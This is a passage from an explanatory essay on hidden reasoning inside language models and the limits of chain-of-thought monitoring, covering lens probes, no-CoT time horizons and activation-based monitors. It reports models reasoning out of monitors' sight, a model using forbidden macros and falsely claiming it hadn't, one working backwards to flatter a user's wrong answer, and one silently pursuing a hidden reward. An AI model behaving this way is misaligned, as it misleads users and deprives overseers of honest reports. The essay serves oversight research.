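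In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors count the copying experiment as evidence that the model responds to instructions. They also point out that nobody can yet explain mechanistically how information gets into the part of the network's activity that the lens reads. Finding out where the 7 comes from would explain a small part of this.

### Calculated or recalled

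The training data of almost any model trained on web text includes 3² = 9 and 9 − 2 = 7. The model may recall these facts one after the other, which would still be two steps, or it may recall the value of "3² − 2" as a whole. If it recalls the whole value, the 9 might appear only because it is closely associated with "3²".

The lens would show the same words in the same order in both cases if the association with 9 forms a few layers earlier. This is plausible, because recognising "3²" involves less of the prompt than recognising the entire expression.

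A longer expression with less familiar numbers, such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, would help. If 21, 42 and 49 appeared at similar depths when Opus 4.5 copies the sentence and when it has to give the answer, it would be hard to attribute them to separate associations. In (38 + 47) × 2 − 9, the values should be 85, 170 and 161. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answer, 161, and neither 170 nor 161 has any obvious connection to the numbers in the prompt.

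The values would need to be numbers with one-token names, since the lens can't find others. Researchers could also make the expressions gradually harder. If the answers disappeared as soon as the expressions became unfamiliar, even though the model could still solve them when asked directly, recall would be the better explanation for 3² − 2. Missing answers would be less informative if the model also had trouble when asked directly.

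### Whether the nine produces the seven

Even if the model does the calculation while copying, the "nine" that the lens finds may play no part in it. Gurnee and colleagues report no intervention on the copying task. Their swaps on problems that the models answer show that Claude models can use the intermediate values the lens finds, but the models may not use them when no answer is required.

Another of their experiments shows why. They gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language, and when it had to name a famous author who wrote in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement, so it wasn't using the word for that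 task.

The word "nine" could likewise be an unused by-product, with the model subtracting 2 from a 9 that it represents in some other form. This is a real possibility for small numbers, since the study's swaps of number words in short questions all failed at normal strength.

Experimenters could test this without any change to the output by replacing "nine" with "twenty" at the copied tokens, in the layers where "nine" appears, and applying the lens to higher layers. If the model uses the value there, "seven" should change to "eighteen". If "seven" remains, the model may have retrieved it from the instruction, so they would have to repeat the swap at the positions of the expression. Using several replacement numbers would make it easier to distinguish a subtraction from a general disturbance.

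If the experimenters asked for the result after the model finished the sentence, a correct answer would prove little, because the model could do the sum again from the instruction still in its context. Asking would be useful if they first changed "seven" to another number at the copied tokens. An answer that followed the change would mean that the model had kept a result there and used it later.

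They could also prevent the later question from attending to the original expression or getting information about it from anything except the copied sentence. If the model still answered 7, the activations at the token positions of the sentence about the painting would have to contain either the result or enough information to compute it. Swapping the 7 there for another number would then help show which they contain.

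## What this means for monitoring written reasoning

The sentence about the painting reveals nothing about the arithmetic that appeared inside Sonnet 4.5 while the model was copying it. But developers rely on reading models' text to find out whether the models are planning something harmful. Defenders of this practice never assumed that models write everything down, so hidden arithmetic doesn't refute it. They argue that the most worrying plans are too long to fit inside a forward pass.

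### The case for reading the CoT

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the best-known version of this argument. The 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They describe a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's CoT and flags suspicious passages, so that developers can block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. Their case rests on four premises:

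1. The most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, require long chains of dependent steps.
2. A single forward pass can't hold a chain that long.
3. The model therefore has to write down some of the steps, using the CoT as working memory.
4. People can understand what it writes.

The limit on path length supports the inference that a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. The length required depends on the model and the task, so the limit alone doesn't establish it. The evidence on hidden computation helps estimate that length, but it has little bearing on whether people can understand the text.

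Models also write down steps they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, rather than a necessity. They consider it useful to a monitor but not robust, because a change in training could remove it. When they wrote their paper, it was unclear how much of the success of chain-of-thought monitoring came from necessity and how much from propensity.

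A model doesn't have to write down all of a plan that is too long for one pass. Suppose a plan takes 40 dependent steps. A model that can do five steps per pass needs at least eight passes, so it has to write down at least seven intermediate results. A model that can do 20 steps per pass might need to write down only one. Written reasoning can therefore leave out most of a plan long before models stop needing to write anything down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

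They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do, but they expect some dangerous actions to need little thought, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, a model that approves payments could do damage by wrongly approving a single one.

### How much planning fits in one pass

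Ward and colleagues estimated a no-CoT horizon of three minutes for GPT-5.5. They think this might be enough for some single decisions, such as whether to comply with an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. It is probably not enough for complex long-term planning, such as deciding to collude with other copies of the same model. They think the 25 minutes they projected for 2030 would allow much more subversion.

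*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Those minutes measure how long the tasks take a person, so the estimate doesn't mean that Astra can silently plan for half an hour. The horizon is also averaged over chess puzzles, crosswords and science questions, which makes it a poor guide to how much of a harmful plan Astra could work out in a single forward pass.

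Developers who want to rely on CoT monitoring therefore need to test for specific dangerous capabilities. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses how to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One requirement is to establish which dangerous capabilities a model has without its CoT and show that it can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. A low average horizon wouldn't show this, because a model can be much better at one type of task than at others.

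OpenAI tested whether long reasoning still has to appear in the text. It selected maths problems that Astra needs 1,000 to 32,000 output tokens to solve, and told it to solve them covertly while doing programming work. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read its chain of thought and actions detected the maths every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

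That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his September 2026 post *Astra is hard to monitor* that maths is especially hard to do without writing out the steps, and that the monitor knew it was looking for a secret maths task. He also argues that a CoT can help with a harmful task without containing anything incriminating. The test is good evidence that Astra can't do such long calculations out of sight, but weaker evidence that a monitor would recognise the written part of an unfamiliar plan.

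### What models leave out in practice

Ward and colleagues stress that they measured how much models could work out without writing it down, and they do not claim that current models are hiding their reasoning. Some models write out reasoning even when they don't need to. Measuring how much models leave out requires separate tests in which the experimenters know what the CoT should mention.

OpenAI has built a set of such tests. In some, experimenters change the prompt in a way that affects the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence. In others, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

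The same was true of Astra, but its CoT was less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that most of the difference came from Astra writing shorter CoTs, which often omitted or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. More of Astra's CoTs were empty or nearly empty. When the two models' CoTs were equally long, the difference shrank, and in several tests it largely disappeared for longer CoTs. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra having both less need and less inclination to write out its reasoning.

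The difference remained even for long CoTs on two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions that included a patient's opinion. The change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT looked independent of the change. On the health test, however, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, an improvement that a monitor would have missed if it ignored the answers.

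Google DeepMind has reported a similar trend. It describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although it still considers the model's chain of thought legible and informative, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

Whether developers can reverse Astra's decline depends on its cause. OpenAI's Pachocki mentions several factors, including that better pretraining makes models much smarter without written reasoning. OpenAI staff say that neither the looped architecture nor direct training on the chain of thought explains the decline. Mowshowitz doubts that greater capability is the whole explanation, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. If OpenAI is right, the outlook is worse, because each more capable model would be harder to monitor.

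### When the written steps do the work

A long CoT is of little use to a monitor if the model has already found its answer and writes the steps only for show. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with short arithmetic problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?

The model writes out the working, finding C = 3, then B = 5, then A = 6. For every layer, token position and variable, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the variable's value from the model's vector. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and no sum appeared in both sets, so the probes couldn't rely on memorised results in the test.

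Before Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, had written anything, the best probes identified C correctly in 51% of cases, B in 23% and A in 18%. The accuracy for A is probably no better than always guessing the most common digit. All three accuracies rose to 100% while the model was writing its working. Each value became readable shortly before the model wrote it, first C, then B, then A. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern on two-step problems.

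Kudo and colleagues then tested whether the final answer depended on computation the model did while writing its working. They replaced some of the model's vectors with vectors from a different problem and counted how often the model gave that problem's answer. Replacing vectors in the written working often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the original question had little effect. Each written step depended mainly on the most recent place in the text that gave the value it needed.

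The probes could often read the result of the first sum while Qwen2.5-7B was still processing the question. But replacing the vectors from the question hardly changed the result the model later wrote in its working. The model seems to have started the sum while processing the question and then done it again in writing. In models from other families, the vectors from the question had a weak effect on the written result.

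Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation, at least in this controlled setting. This is good evidence that models can use written steps as working memory, but it doesn't show that these models needed to. Every prompt contained worked examples in the same format, and Yu found that the much larger Qwen2.5-72B could answer chains of three additions and subtractions almost perfectly without writing any steps. The probes could also have missed values that the model stored in a more complicated form.

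Even here, the text and the internal values sometimes differed. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong result, the probes had often detected the correct one a few tokens earlier. Kudo and colleagues don't know why the model went wrong.

### When they don't

Lindsey and colleagues found clearer mismatches between what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote and what it computed. In one case, the model answered 36 + 59 and then explained its answer with the method taught in school, which it had not used. In another case, the mismatch was in the written working itself, not in a later explanation.

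Researchers asked Haiku to calculate 5 × cos(23423) and round down, and told it that the user had worked out 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3. The graph of Haiku's internal activity showed that it had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. Without a suggested answer, Haiku still wrote down a value for the cosine, but the graph contained no sign that it had calculated one.

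On an easier problem, 5 × √0.64, Haiku's internal steps did match its written working. The working looked much the same in all three cases, so a reader couldn't have told from the text alone which one was genuine.

Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement between these results and those of Kudo and colleagues. If a task is easy enough for one pass, the model may reach an answer before writing reasons for it. Kudo and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a probe could predict the model's answers to sports questions before the model wrote anything, but struggled to do so on a multi-step logic task. The cosine was difficult in another way, because Haiku couldn't calculate it reliably even in writing. Written steps are most likely to be genuine when the task is too long for one pass but the model can do each step.

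As models do more computation in a single forward pass, more tasks become easy enough for them to reach the answer before writing out any reasoning. A monitor would then get less information from the chain of thought, even if it stayed just as long and well written.

### Whether people can follow the text

The premise that people can understand a CoT needs its own evidence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate each CoT for legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer the text contains. Low coverage may be a sign of hidden steps, but it doesn't show whether the model carried out a missing step internally, recalled the result or guessed.

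OpenAI includes an assessment of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute found that Astra's written reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models and more often contains unclear phrases, but that people can generally understand it. The institute tested only single exchanges, and it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible later in long tasks.

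Training for shorter CoTs can reduce coverage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On graduate-level science questions, a combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale of 0 to 4. They then rewarded the model for writing CoTs that made its output easier to predict, giving most weight to the least informative CoTs. This recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens.

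The reward is computed from several chains of thought (CoTs) and outputs sampled for the same prompt. A CoT gets a high reward if the output that followed it is much more probable after that CoT than after the others. A constraint also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given CoT, so that it can't easily invent a private code.

The method is promising, but it doesn't directly reward a model for writing down hidden steps. A CoT that only stated the answer would make the output easy to predict without revealing how the model found it. The improvement in coverage suggests that the CoTs did more than state the answer. To test the effect on hidden reasoning, researchers would need to measure whether the model uses the added steps, for example with interventions like those of Kudo and colleagues.

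### Testing every new model

Ward and colleagues propose that AI companies measure the no-CoT horizon of their models as a lower bound on how much reasoning a monitor might miss. Their tests need little computing power because the model writes only short answers. Korbak and colleagues had already called for tests of reasoning without CoT. They also want companies to publish monitorability results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and to use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

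For example, OpenAI published the result of the UK AI Security Institute's no-CoT test of Astra in the model's system card. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, so independent testers have to instruct the model to answer immediately.

Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about CoT monitoring. From 21 candidates they chose five indicators:

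- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw CoT and relevant details of the architecture
- how easily people can read the CoT
- how well it reflects the model's actual computation
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
- how much better a monitor does with the CoT than with actions alone.

None of the three companies reports all five, but each of the five has been reported by at least one company. Most of the figures come from the companies' own private tests, which makes them hard to check or compare. Davies and Bearman recommend a further audit by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent verification organisation.

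Their list doesn't include a no-CoT horizon. They propose to check whether a model still needs its CoT by examining its architecture, but that isn't enough for a model like Astra. By OpenAI's account, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, yet it can do far more without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who looked only at the architecture would have missed most of that change. A no-CoT test would have detected it but couldn't have explained it.

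Measuring monitorability also needs a threshold to have an effect. OpenAI says it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said where the limit is. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra despite publishing the decline in monitorability, which they take as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough.

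### Reading activations as well as text

If a model takes a step without writing it down, a monitor has to look for it in the activations. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI says that chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute. OpenAI is studying activation-based methods, and Anthropic has already used some to examine its models.

One of these is the Jacobian lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that it found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" during safety tests in which the model's output didn't make such reasoning explicit. It also found "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the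 lens found "secretly" and "trick".

The lens can provide leads, but Gurnee and colleagues don't consider it sufficient. They believe it captures the relevant representations only approximately and incompletely. The basic version misses concepts without a one-token name, and the lens couldn't decode much of the calculation even in their arithmetic example. Developers therefore can't treat the absence of suspicious words as evidence that a model has no harmful plan.

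A list of words also leaves the reader to guess how the words are related. "Reward" might mean that the model is trying to earn a reward, or only that the prompt mentions one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole sentences.

They train one copy of the model to describe an internal vector in words, and another to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. If h is the original vector, V(h) the description and R(V(h)) the reconstruction, the training tries to reduce

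‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The finished systems reproduce 60–80% of the variation in the vectors. Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first train the describing copy on ordinary summaries of text and then penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point.

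Anthropic used this method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a programming tool that the experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis of the network supported this. It found features for a number ending in 91 while the model was reading the problem, and it showed that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier result than to the tool's.

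This hidden computation occurred in a realistic setting and affected what the user learned. The answer was right, but someone reading the transcript would naturally have assumed it came from the tool. A monitor comparing the tool's output with the answer could have detected the conflict, but not the calculation that caused it.

The method also found a more worrying case in Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line saying that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written output contained none of this reasoning.

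Interventions give some evidence that such descriptions reflect information the model uses. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced the reward for even numbers with a penalty in the descriptions. They converted the old and new descriptions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then chose odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same type had less effect.

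However, the descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not claims about what the model believes or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

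Tracing hidden chains of steps this way has two further difficulties. The evaluated systems each read a single layer, about two thirds of the way up the network, but you can see the order of 21, 42 and 49 only by comparing layers. The copy that writes the description can also do its own arithmetic. If a vector contains the expression 3² − 2 but not its value, the description might still mention 7 because the copy worked it out. The Jacobian lens can't do this, because it only applies fixed matrices and a rescaling. Sentences are easier to interpret than the lens's lists of words, but a number in a sentence is weaker evidence that the original model calculated it.
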